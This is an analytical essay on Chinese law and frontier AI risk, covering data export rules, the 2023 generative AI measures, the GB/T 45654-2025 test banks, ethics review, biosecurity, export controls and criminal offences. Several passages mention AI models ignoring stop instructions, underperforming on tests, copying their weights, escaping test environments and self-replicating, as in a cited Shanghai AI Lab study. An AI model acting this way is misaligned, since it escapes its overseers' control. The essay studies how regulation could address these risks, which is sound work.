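Data law makes it easy to send model weights abroad as long as they count as general data. Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* reports a senior official in the CAC's data bureau as saying that the controls on data exports cover only important data and personal information. If weights were important data, the developer would first need to pass a security assessment organised by the CAC. Even then, this requirement covers data that a company collects or produces in its operations inside mainland China, so a developer that trained its model in a Malaysian data centre could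 argue that the weights were never exported from China.

Article 25 of the law subjects data that are controlled items to export control but leaves the details to export law. The Shanghai municipal government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025) likewise leaves technical data on controlled items, and data covered by the technology export rules, to the Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law. A developer could therefore meet the CAC's requirements and still need the commerce ministry's permission if its weights involved a technology under export restrictions. The AI technology controls the ministry proposed in October 2026 could make this more common.

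Open release raises the problems of both foreign access and theft, because anyone can download weights from a public website. The law does not prohibit open release if the weights are general data. If they are important data, uploading them to a foreign platform would require the CAC's assessment, and a company that skipped it could be fined up to RMB 10 million in serious cases.

Article 33 of the Regulations also obliges authorities at provincial level or above to order changes or make a company stop handling important data if its handling of that data may endanger national security. An order to stop handling a set of model weights would prevent the company from releasing them or using them to run a chatbot.

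The Regulations require a risk assessment before a company "provides" important data to another handler, but the Data Security Law lists providing and disclosing data as separate activities. Read literally, the rules leave an odd gap, because a developer would have to assess the risk before giving weights to one business partner but not before releasing them publicly.

Some scholars have proposed dedicated rules. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. As Cheung and Wang describe the plan, ordinary open-source technology would need a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. These tiers closely resemble the law's categories of general, important and core data. Huang Li, another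 scholar they cite, would ban the publication of weights that could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, which no published data grade yet measures.

### Harm from a model whose data are secure

A developer could encrypt its weights, keep its training data clean and never lose a file, and its model could still give a paying customer useful advice on making a virus spread more easily.

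The best argument that data law still applies relies on the law's references to use. Data security includes the lawful use of data, and Article 9 of the Regulations requires handlers to guard against crimes committed *by means of* network data as well as crimes that target it. Running a model means calculating with its weights, so a customer who uses the model to commit a crime has in a sense used the developer's data to commit it. On this reading, the developer would have to take measures against misuse, perhaps including tests of whether the model refuses requests for help with crimes.

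This argument is stronger than its equivalent under the Cybersecurity Law, but it probably still fails. The customer never held the weights, and the developer was using them lawfully. The same reasoning would make a map company responsible for a burglar who planned a route on its website. Article 9 also lists encryption, backup, access control and authentication as examples of measures, all of which protect data from people. The phrase "other necessary measures" would have to be read very broadly to cover a test of what information a model can give about viruses.

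The Chinese article *大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式* takes a wider view. It argues that the criminal risks of large models are essentially data risks, and would use data offences to regulate a model's input, computation and output. If that is right, data law covers nearly every harm from a model. But the article also proposes a new offence of illegally handling data to fix defects in the existing offences, so its approach depends partly on legislation China doesn't have.

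The Data Security Law covers loss of control only when data are moved or another party's systems are harmed. A model that sends its weights to another server has leaked data, and an agent that breaks into a company's systems to collect files may put its operator in breach of Article 18. The law may not cover a model that ignores an instruction to stop or deliberately underperforms in a test, because it can do either without moving any data.

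Officials could try to restrict such a model under Article 51 of the Regulations, which lets them require a company to suspend a service when its data handling carries a relatively large security risk. They would first have to explain the risk to the data. The same article forbids inspectors to collect business information unrelated to network data security, so a developer with alarming results from a pathogen test would have a reasonable legal argument for withholding them.

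## The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services come closer to regulating models than the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law does. They cover how a provider trains its model, what the model produces and what the provider must explain to inspectors. But they apply only to services offered to the public, and the heavier penalties for breaking them come from other laws.

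### Legal basis and coverage

The CAC issued the Measures by Order No. 15 of 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 1 lists four laws as their basis, according to the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023): the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The public draft of April 2023 did not list the last of these, which is mainly about state support for research.

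Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with text, images, audio, video or other content. Under Article 22, this includes companies that sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The Measures don't define "the public", so a company that sells API access only to a few large customers might argue that those customers don't count. The Measures don't cover services provided only to foreign customers, even if the company is Chinese.

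Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the drafters took this exemption from public comments. In its view, the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work.

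English readers may overestimate how much the research exemption in the final text narrowed the rules. In DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), the draft applies to research and development and, separately, to public services. The Chinese sentence can equally mean that the draft covered people who develop or use generative AI products *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered pure research, and the final text only made this explicit.

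### Duties of providers

Article 4 deals mostly with content. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate material such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity or false and harmful information. Providers must also take measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and optimise the model.

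The part of Article 4 closest to capability risk forbids endangering other people's physical or mental health. A regulator could use it against a chatbot that had given someone instructions for making a poison. It would be much harder to use against a model that could give such instructions but had so far refused every request, because the service would not yet have endangered anyone.

Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information (unless another legal ground applies), and work to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. These requirements do not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, since a lawfully acquired collection of virology papers would probably meet them better than most text on the internet.

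Article 7 also requires providers to follow the "regulatory requirements" of the departments in charge. The CAC could try to use this phrase to ban weapons data from training sets, but it would still need a basis in a law or a State Council text, because the phrase appears in the CAC's own rule.

Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video as the earlier deep synthesis rules specify, and later rules have added detail. Labels help people recognise fakes but do little to reduce the other dangers of a capable model.

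Article 14 is more useful. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. A developer that found a customer using its model to break into a hospital's network would therefore have to tell the authorities as well as stop helping.

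But the article doesn't cover harmful actions that a model takes on its own well. If an agent escaped from a test environment without anyone asking it to, there might be no illegal content and no user breaking the law. The duty also applies only once the provider discovers a violation, and the Measures don't specify how closely a provider must watch its users.

Article 19 gives inspectors a better way to learn about dangerous capabilities than the Data Security Law does. Providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. (The English translation has "models" where the Chinese has "scale".) An inspector could reasonably ask for the results of a pathogen test the company has already run, as part of the company's explanation of how its model works,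 but the article does not clearly let the inspector require the company to run one.

### The April 2023 draft and the penalties

The final text is gentler than the draft in several ways.

| Subject | April 2023 draft (DigiChina) | Final text (AGORA) |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every generative AI service offered to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society |
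| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Retraining after unlawful output | Within three months | No deadline |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service; writing malware is a listed example | Act against "illegal activities" and report them; no examples |
| Penalties where higher laws are silent | Warning, criticism, order to correct; then suspension or termination of service and a fine of RMB 10,000–100,000 | Warning, criticism, order to correct; then suspension of service |

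Both the draft and the final text require officials to apply the penalties in higher-ranking laws first. Under Article 21 of the final text, if a violation is also punishable under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another law, the agency applies the penalty in that law. The milder measures in the table apply only to violations that no law or administrative regulation penalises.

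The accounting firm PwC, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), interpreted the removal of the fine and termination as penalties as a preference for guiding companies to correct their mistakes. The fine would have made little difference to frontier developers, since its maximum was the ordinary ceiling for departmental rules.

The penalty for breaching the Measures therefore depends on the higher laws. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a provider that trains on personal information without a legal ground can be fined up to RMB 50 million or 5% of its annual turnover. But none of the four laws named in Article 21 has a penalty for failing to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. Even if the CAC could validly add a duty to run this test to the Measures, a provider that ignored it would normally get a warning and an order to do the test.

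If the provider still refused to correct the violation, the CAC could order it to suspend the service, which would hurt far more than the fine in the draft. But this power has a weak legal basis, because a departmental rule can't create suspension of business as a penalty. The CAC could argue that the suspension isn't a penalty because it lasts only until the provider corrects the violation. That argument seems good where the provider can fix the problem, but it is weaker where the CAC suspends a service simply because the violation was serious, which Article 21 also allows.

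### What the filing assessment tests

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a model already on file.

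This threshold is based on influence over the public, which is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. It would cover a chatbot that writes poems for millions of people but might exclude a biology model with a few hundred specialist users.

The Measures don't list what the assessment must examine, but refer to "relevant state provisions". The draft named the CAC's 2018 provisions on assessing internet services that can influence public opinion. The final text presumably refers to the same provisions, since Article 17 repeats the key phrase from their title. The 2018 provisions cover matters such as checking users' identities, keeping logs and preventing the spread of illegal information. They predate modern chatbots and don't require any test of what a model can do.

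The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 supplies most of the technical detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. In CSET's translation, the standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of these risks and update it monthly.

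| Category of risk | Number of risks | Minimum test questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks or to escape human control. Some dangerous answers, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, could count as endangering national security or other people's health. A provider could add questions about nerve agents under those headings, but it can satisfy the standard without them.

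The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so providers have some freedom to choose the rest. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the standard's procedures cover user safety but prioritize the regime's political security. The numbers partly support this. The first category, which includes subversion and separatism, has the highest minimum, and providers need at least 200 filter keywords for each of its risks, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. But that category also covers terrorism, pornography and false information, and the standard requires as many test questions for each kind of discrimination as for each risk in the first category.

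#### Pass rates

The scoring would also work poorly for dangerous capabilities. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. That threshold may be sensible for rude or biased remarks, but a single complete and correct answer about weapons could be enough for someone to do great harm.

The 90% threshold also applies to the combined score across all risks. If one risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest safely.

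In a separate test, the model must refuse 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but this question bank only has to cover the risks in the first two categories. The standard also requires models to answer all questions that are neither obviously extreme nor obviously designed to produce illegal or unhealthy information. Read literally, this requirement would cover many innocent-looking questions about growing viruses. But a cautious model would probably not fail for refusing them, because the required questions for detecting excessive refusal concern subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health.

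#### Other requirements that help with safety

Some requirements outside the list of 31 risks are more relevant to frontier safety:

- Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted, and must deal with any they find.
- They must keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users, which makes it harder for an intruder to get from one to the other.
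- They must watch for malicious inputs and have emergency measures for the model.
- They must reassess safety after important updates.

The backdoor check comes closest to testing for loss of control, but it is designed to detect sabotage by outsiders. During ordinary training, a model could develop a tendency to resist shutdown without anyone planting it.

#### The sentence about long-term risks

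An earlier version of the 2025 standard went further in its wording. TC260 published it in February 2024 as a technical document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). Its general provisions included an instruction, absent from the 2025 standard, for providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

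The practical loss was probably small. Providers had to submit an assessment report when they filed, but they could carry out the assessment themselves, and it covered only chapters 5 to 8 of the document. The sentence about long-term risks was in chapter 4, so even in 2024 a company could pass without showing that it had looked for any of these risks. The drafters may have thought that the AI Safety Governance Framework, which first appeared seven months later, was a better place to address them.

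The final standard has more detail than its predecessors on other subjects, including new sections, according to AI Safety in China, on synthetic training data and on models that run on users' own devices. If TC260 wanted the standard to cover dangerous capabilities, it could reuse much of the existing question banks, sampling and reassessment. But it would need a different pass mark and, for agents, tests of what the model does as well as what it writes.

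### The argument over the exemption

Zhu Yue of Tongji University and several co-authors defended China's approach in the journal Science in October 2025. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that the article lists the exemptions for research and open-source release among the six pillars of the Chinese system. A developer that posts a model on GitHub or Hugging Face, or uses it only for academic work, does not have to file it. Zhang and colleagues quote the article's claim that the Chinese framework has created an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment".

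The co-authors include Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two scholarly proposals for an AI law, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both companies have an obvious interest in keeping open release free of paperwork. But according to AI Safety in China, the authors also acknowledge that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks", suggest "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and urge Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures.

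The exemption makes sense for content control. Text that nobody outside a laboratory reads can't mislead or inflame the public. Webster adds that running the most capable open-weight models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Most people in China will therefore use these models through online services, which are subject to the content rules.

The exemption also protects safety research. For example, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab built scenarios that might lead AI agents to copy themselves, such as a sudden surge in system load. AI Safety in China reports that more than half of the 21 models the researchers tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A duty to file every experimental model would slow such research, and some experiments require models that would fail a content test.

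But the same experiment shows why the argument from content doesn't apply to capability risk. A model can copy itself, or someone can steal it, before the public has used it, so waiting until a company launches a service is too late for these risks.

The "more cautious approach" that Zhu and co-authors recommend would be hard to build into Article 2 as it stands. The exemption depends on whether a service is offered to the public, so a student's small language model and the most capable unreleased model in China are treated the same. Regulators would need a criterion to distinguish them, such as training compute or capability test results. Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that proposals to regulate open models in tiers had not yet been adopted in legislation.

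### What the exemption leaves unregulated

The exemption removes only the duties in the Measures. A laboratory that offers no public service must still protect its network and data under other laws.

#### Training

If a model later becomes part of a public service, several duties apply to how it was developed. Article 7 covers the data used to train it, and an inspector can ask about that data under Article 19. But the Measures don't require a developer to tell anyone about a training run in progress, or to stop the run if the model turns out to be dangerous.

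The Measures don't seem to cover a company's unreleased models, even if the company also runs a public chatbot, as Moonshot does. The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the Measures only to the provision of services, and an unreleased model isn't part of a service. A regulator might still read the article's exemption narrowly. It covers companies that "have not provided" generative AI services to the public, so on this reading Moonshot would lose the exemption for everything it develops.

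#### Internal deployment

A company can also use an unreleased model, without filing it, to write software, manage its servers or help design the next model. If TC260 is right that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, this kind of use deserves at least as much attention as public chatbots. The CAC might first learn of a problem from an incident report under the Cybersecurity Law, after the model had done some damage.

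#### Posting weights

It is less certain whether the Measures cover the release of open-weight models, because they don't mention open source. A regulator who wanted to include it could point to Article 22, which defines providers as those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means". Releasing weights could count as one of those other means, because it lets people generate the same text as they could on the developer's website.

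Posting weights alone is probably not a service, because a file generates nothing until somebody runs it. The other duties also depend on a continuing relationship with users. Providers must sign agreements with registered users, keep the service stable, handle complaints and cut off people who break the law. A developer that has only uploaded a file has no accounts to suspend and can't stop a downloaded copy from generating anything. If another company uses the weights to run a public chatbot, that company becomes the provider.

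This argument is weaker for weights on a Chinese platform than on a foreign one, because the developer is then plainly offering them to people in mainland China, though it is still offering a file.

GB/T 45654-2025 shows that rules can cover models on users' own hardware. When a provider installs a model on a phone, for example, the standard requires a security module that filters output and keeps logs, as well as security patches from the provider. These rules work because the user activates the service through an official channel. But people who download raw weights need no activation and can remove any filter included with the weights.

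The filing duty can therefore arise after a model's weights are already public. A developer might train a frontier model, use it internally for three months, post the weights and then launch a chatbot. On the usual reading of Article 2, it has to file only for the chatbot. If the assessment then revealed a dangerous capability, the CAC could keep the chatbot offline, but anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have the model.

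## Laws on research ethics, biosecurity, exports, crime and civil liability

The 2023 Interim Measures do not apply to a laboratory that trains a dangerous model but never offers it to the public, and the laws on networks and data mostly require such a laboratory to secure its computers. Rules on research ethics cover what it studies and builds. Laws on biosecurity, exports, crime and civil liability each cover part of the remaining danger.

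| Legal basis | Who must comply | Main duty or ban | Main penalty | Capability risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Progress Law; 2026 ethics review measures | Universities, institutes and companies that do AI research | Ethics review before a project starts | Correction order; in serious cases, exclusion from state-funded research | Potentially any, depending on the reviewers |
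| Biosecurity Law | Anyone who does biotechnology research; everyone, for weapons | Risk classification, approval or filing; no help with biological weapons | Fine of up to RMB 10 million, or more where illegal gains are large | Biological misuse |
| Foreign Trade Law and technology export rules | Anyone who transfers listed technology abroad | Registration now; a licence or a ban once the new list takes effect | Fine based on illegal gains; prosecution | Cyberattack tools, the strongest models and agents |
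| Criminal Law | Individuals and companies | No supply of intrusion tools; no refusal to correct security failures | Up to seven years in prison for the first, three for the second | Mostly cyberattacks |
| Civil Code | Anyone at fault for harm | Compensation | Damages | Any, once somebody is hurt |

### Ethics review of AI research

Article 103 of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, makes research institutes, universities and companies responsible for the ethics of their own scientific work. They must set up a review mechanism and review their activities under "relevant state provisions". Article 107 bans research that endangers national security or human health, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics.

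Article 103 does fairly well on the five questions for identifying an enforceable duty. It names companies, and an inspector can check whether a review took place. It refers to state provisions in general terms, so ministries can supply the detail.

Ten government departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026. According to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, the measures cover all AI activities. The science ministry coordinates the system, and MIIT and other authorities implement and supervise it.

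#### The legal rank of the measures

Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) calls the measures China's first dedicated regulations on the subject, while Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline. The way they were issued supports Xinhua's term. The departments attached the measures to a notice (MIIT Lianke [2026] No. 75, translated by GMT8 Press), whereas a departmental rule would normally come with a signed order.

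If the measures are only a guidance document, they can't create penalties. But a developer that skipped the review would still breach Article 103 of the law, which imposes the duty to review. The measures would then serve as the "state provisions" that explain how to carry out the review.

#### The committee

AI Safety in China reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. An institution can also pay an outside service centre to do the review.

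Under the general measures on ethics review that the government issued in 2023, an ethics review committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. It normally decides within 30 days whether to approve a project, ask for changes or reject it, and it checks approved projects at least once a year.

Xinhua lists human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness as the main points of an AI review. Reviewers also look at how the developer chose its training data. They could therefore ask why a training set contains detailed papers on enhancing viruses, or whether anyone can stop an agent once it starts work. This review is the closest that current Chinese rules come to examining loss of control before a frontier model is trained.

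The thoroughness of the review depends on the committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the system to the 2023 measures, under which institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. A company that has already reserved thousands of chips for a training run will probably not choose committee members who are likely to cancel it. The reviewers may also have quite different concerns. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes the committees' task as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

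#### The second review by experts

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. There are three categories:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health;
- models and applications that can shape public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health.

An agent that adjusts the controls of a chemical plant clearly belongs in the third category. A general-purpose agent is harder to place, because its developer may not know whether customers will use it to book flights or run a power station. The developer could argue that the third category covers only systems built for dangerous settings. Experts might still review the model under the second category, since a popular chatbot can influence public opinion, but the reason for that review would have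 little to do with autonomy.

The final measures include a safeguard against conflicts of interest. According to AI Safety in China, a service centre may conduct the first review or the expert review of a project, but not both.

The 2023 measures do not require the second review, by experts, if the state already has an approval procedure for the activity that includes ethical requirements. A developer might avoid the review by arguing that the algorithm filing for its chatbot is such a procedure. That argument seems weak for a model that hasn't reached the filing stage, and the filing doesn't test for autonomy.

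#### Research without a public service

The ethics duty begins with research and development, whether or not the public ever gets access to the model. A company that trains a model for its own engineers is exempt from the Interim Measures but still has to review the project. The same applies to a laboratory that intends only to publish the weights. The review can therefore come early enough to change the training plan, whereas a filing assessment covers a finished model.

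The penalties are much weaker. Article 112 of the law lets officials order a correction, end a publicly funded project, recover the money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and temporarily bar the institution from state-funded research and from applying for research licences. The article refers to administrative penalties "according to law" but doesn't set a fine. Losing access to state funding would be very serious for a university but might not be for a developer financed by Alibaba or by private investors, although such a developer would surely want to avoid a ministry publicly condemning its ethics.

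It is also uncertain whether a missed review is enough for a penalty. Article 112 punishes research that is dangerous or violates scientific ethics, so a company could claim that its unreviewed project was harmless. The 2023 measures help the regulator by listing unapproved research as a violation, but they too leave the punishment to other laws.

Officials are still working out how to run the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that MIIT would start in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. It mentioned the risks of algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. According to AI Safety in China, two government-affiliated institutes plan standards on ethics risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. If the risk assessment standard included tests for dangerous capabilities, committees would have a reason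 to ask for them. Without such a standard, two committees could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same agent is controllable.

### The Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, places strong controls on biotechnology research, which apply even when the idea for the research comes from a chatbot. For example, a laboratory that tries an AI-generated method for making a virus more transmissible must classify the project's risk and follow the rules for that class.

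Whether the model's developer is also bound depends mainly on how Article 85 defines biotechnology research, development and application. The definition covers scientific and technical activities that use the principles of science and engineering to understand, modify, synthesise or use organisms. The word "understand" makes it broad. A company that trains a model on viral genomes to predict which mutations help a virus spread is using engineering to understand organisms, even if it owns no laboratory.

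The definition fits a general-purpose developer much less well. Moonshot's engineers include biology papers in a training set because they want a model that can answer questions on every subject, and few people would call that biotechnology research. But the company might come under the law for part of its work, for example if it trained a version of the model to design proteins or hired a laboratory to check whether instructions the model gave worked.

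#### Duties and penalties

A developer that does biotechnology research is responsible for its safety and must have measures to control the risks. Article 36 divides research and development into high, medium and low risk. The science, health and agriculture ministries write the criteria and the catalogue with other departments. Under Article 38, high-risk and medium-risk projects need official approval or a filing, as well as a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

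Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law does not grant this kind of rule-making power. The ministries could add the training of certain biological models to the catalogue without new legislation, as long as it fits the law's definition of biotechnology research. They would find it harder to add every frontier model on the ground that it contains some virology knowledge.

Under Article 74, an organisation that does prohibited biotechnology research faces a fine of RMB 1 million to 10 million, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those are RMB 1 million or more. Officials can also confiscate technical materials and equipment, which might include a model's weights and the computers that store them. For breaches of the safety rules on permitted research, fines start at RMB 20,000. If the organisation refuses to correct the problem or causes serious harm, the fine can reach RMB 2 million and officials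 also order the research to stop.

#### Help with biological weapons

Article 61 applies to everyone, so the definition of biotechnology research doesn't limit it. It bans the development of biological weapons and forbids anyone to incite, fund or assist, by any means, others in developing them. A chatbot that gives a terrorist step-by-step instructions for producing anthrax is assisting in the ordinary sense of the word.

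A developer that didn't know about the terrorist may not have assisted them, because assisting somebody usually implies knowing what they are doing. The article doesn't require anyone to take precautions against unknowing help, and the law sets no administrative fine for breaking this ban. Article 61 would be a good basis for acting against a company that learned of such a customer and kept answering their questions, but a poor basis for requiring tests before release.

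Article 62 may be more useful to regulators. It directs State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for biological terrorism or weapons, and to supervise these items more strictly. A model specialised in designing pathogens could reasonably count as such technology. But the article doesn't specify what the owner of a listed technology must do, so a listing alone might have little effect.

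In practice, the CAC and the science, health and agriculture ministries would also need to agree on who should examine a model that is both an online service and a tool for biology. The ministries control the catalogue of risky research. However, one of AI Safety in China's September 2026 issues has a headline about China's AI regulator flagging loss of control and biological risks from AI, and the CAC is therefore likely to be the regulator that notices a problem with a chatbot.

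### The 2026 export controls

Export control has the clearest legal basis of the five areas. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law requires the commerce ministry, together with other departments, to draw up a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The State Council's regulations on technology trade set out the licensing procedure and penalties. The commerce and science ministries can control a new technology by adding it to the catalogue.

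In MOFCOM's notice of 16 October 2026, they proposed to do this for 23 AI technologies, with a public consultation until 15 November. Registration began on the day of the notice and continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use. In the ministry's questions and answers on the notice, its spokesperson said exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

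The ministry cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis for the registration duty and stated that it had approval. It probably mentioned approval because the law has long allowed temporary restrictions on technologies outside the catalogue if the State Council approves them. The registration duty shows how quickly a ministry can impose obligations on AI companies when an existing law gives it the power.

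#### What the draft covers

Two Chinese commentaries describe the technical limits: 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine 南风窗, and *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state-media account 玉渊谭天.

| Subject | Proposed export ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on China's core data | Models offered as a service after training on important data; core technology of models that involve at least 10^26 computing operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
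| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work | Agents above certain limits, for example for planning at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum accuracy rates |
| Cyberattacks | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
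| Computing power | None | Design of AI chips; high-speed connections for large computing clusters |

The laws and rules on networks, data and AI services contain no comparable line between frontier and ordinary models. A model can fall under this restriction because of the computing power involved, its size or its capability, so a small but unusually strong model isn't automatically exempt. But under the top-ten test, a model could stop being restricted because ten better ones had appeared, even if it remained just as useful to a hacker.

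The spokesperson justified the controls partly by capability risk, saying that terrorists or other hostile groups could attack critical infrastructure and defence systems if they obtained technology for generating malicious code. The controls are also meant to guard against loss of control over technology and its improper spread. But the limits on chips, ownership and data suggest that the ministries also want to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣智慧 links the controls to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Chinese authorities prohibited the deal.

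#### Open-weight models

The draft's controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), future open releases can get automatic licences. The spokesperson said this would let a company export almost as soon as it files.

荣智慧 applies the limits to particular models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The exemption for public technology doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0 because it is closed. The published versions of the other three can still circulate freely.

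The first companies to register seem to have had no trouble. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration and then proceeded with open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests that officials regard an open release as a form of overseas licensing, and shows that registration creates a record of a release without necessarily delaying it. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply.

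Access through an API, a website or an app doesn't count as exporting the model's technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is considerably milder than the limits they discussed.

The export controls are almost the reverse of what capability risk would justify. A developer that installs an unpublished restricted model on one foreign hospital's servers may need a full licence, even though it could check who the hospital is and what it wants. If the developer posts the same weights for everyone, including criminals, it gets an automatic licence. The controls don't cover a foreign hacker who uses the model through an API. These rules suit a policy of selling Chinese AI abroad while keeping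 ownership at home much better than they suit a policy of preventing misuse.

The proposed bans could be stricter than restrictions. Liu Hongmei, one of the two lawyers, explained that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technology but can't export banned technology. Read literally, the ban on technology for generating malicious code might cover any frontier model that can write and disguise malware, which would make it illegal to publish the model's weights. The ministries more likely mean systems built to generate malicious code, since the literal reading would stop the open release of many strong coding models and contradict the ministries' promise to support open source.

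Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping open models from leaving the country but is making clear that it can. That seems right. The ministries grant automatic licences as a convenience and could later withdraw them for models above a certain capability. They would need to act before a model's release, because the exemption for public technology protects the weights afterwards.

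#### Penalties

The notice doesn't name a penalty for failing to register, but the State Council's regulations on technology trade set penalties for exporting banned technology, or restricted technology without a licence. Serious cases can lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or disclosure of state secrets. In less serious cases, the commerce ministry can issue a warning, confiscate the illegal gains and impose a fine of one to five times their value. This fine can be calculated for a company that sells a model to a foreign buyer, but a developer that gives its weights away may have no gains on which to base it.

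### Criminal offences

Criminal law matters to developers because their managers could go to prison, but the offences closest to AI were written for hackers and careless website operators. Most of the argument in an AI case would be about what the developer knew.

#### Supplying tools for intrusion

Article 285 of the Criminal Law prohibits supplying a program or tool specifically for breaking into computer systems or illegally controlling them. It also prohibits supplying any program or tool to someone the supplier knows is committing such an intrusion. Both offences carry up to three years in prison in serious circumstances and three to seven years in particularly serious ones. A company can be fined, and the managers responsible face the same punishment as individuals.

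The threshold for serious circumstances is low. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office, any of the following is generally enough: supplying a tool 20 times, earning RMB 5,000 (about $740) illegally, or causing losses of RMB 10,000. An AI company with thousands of customers would pass it almost immediately if its model met the other conditions.

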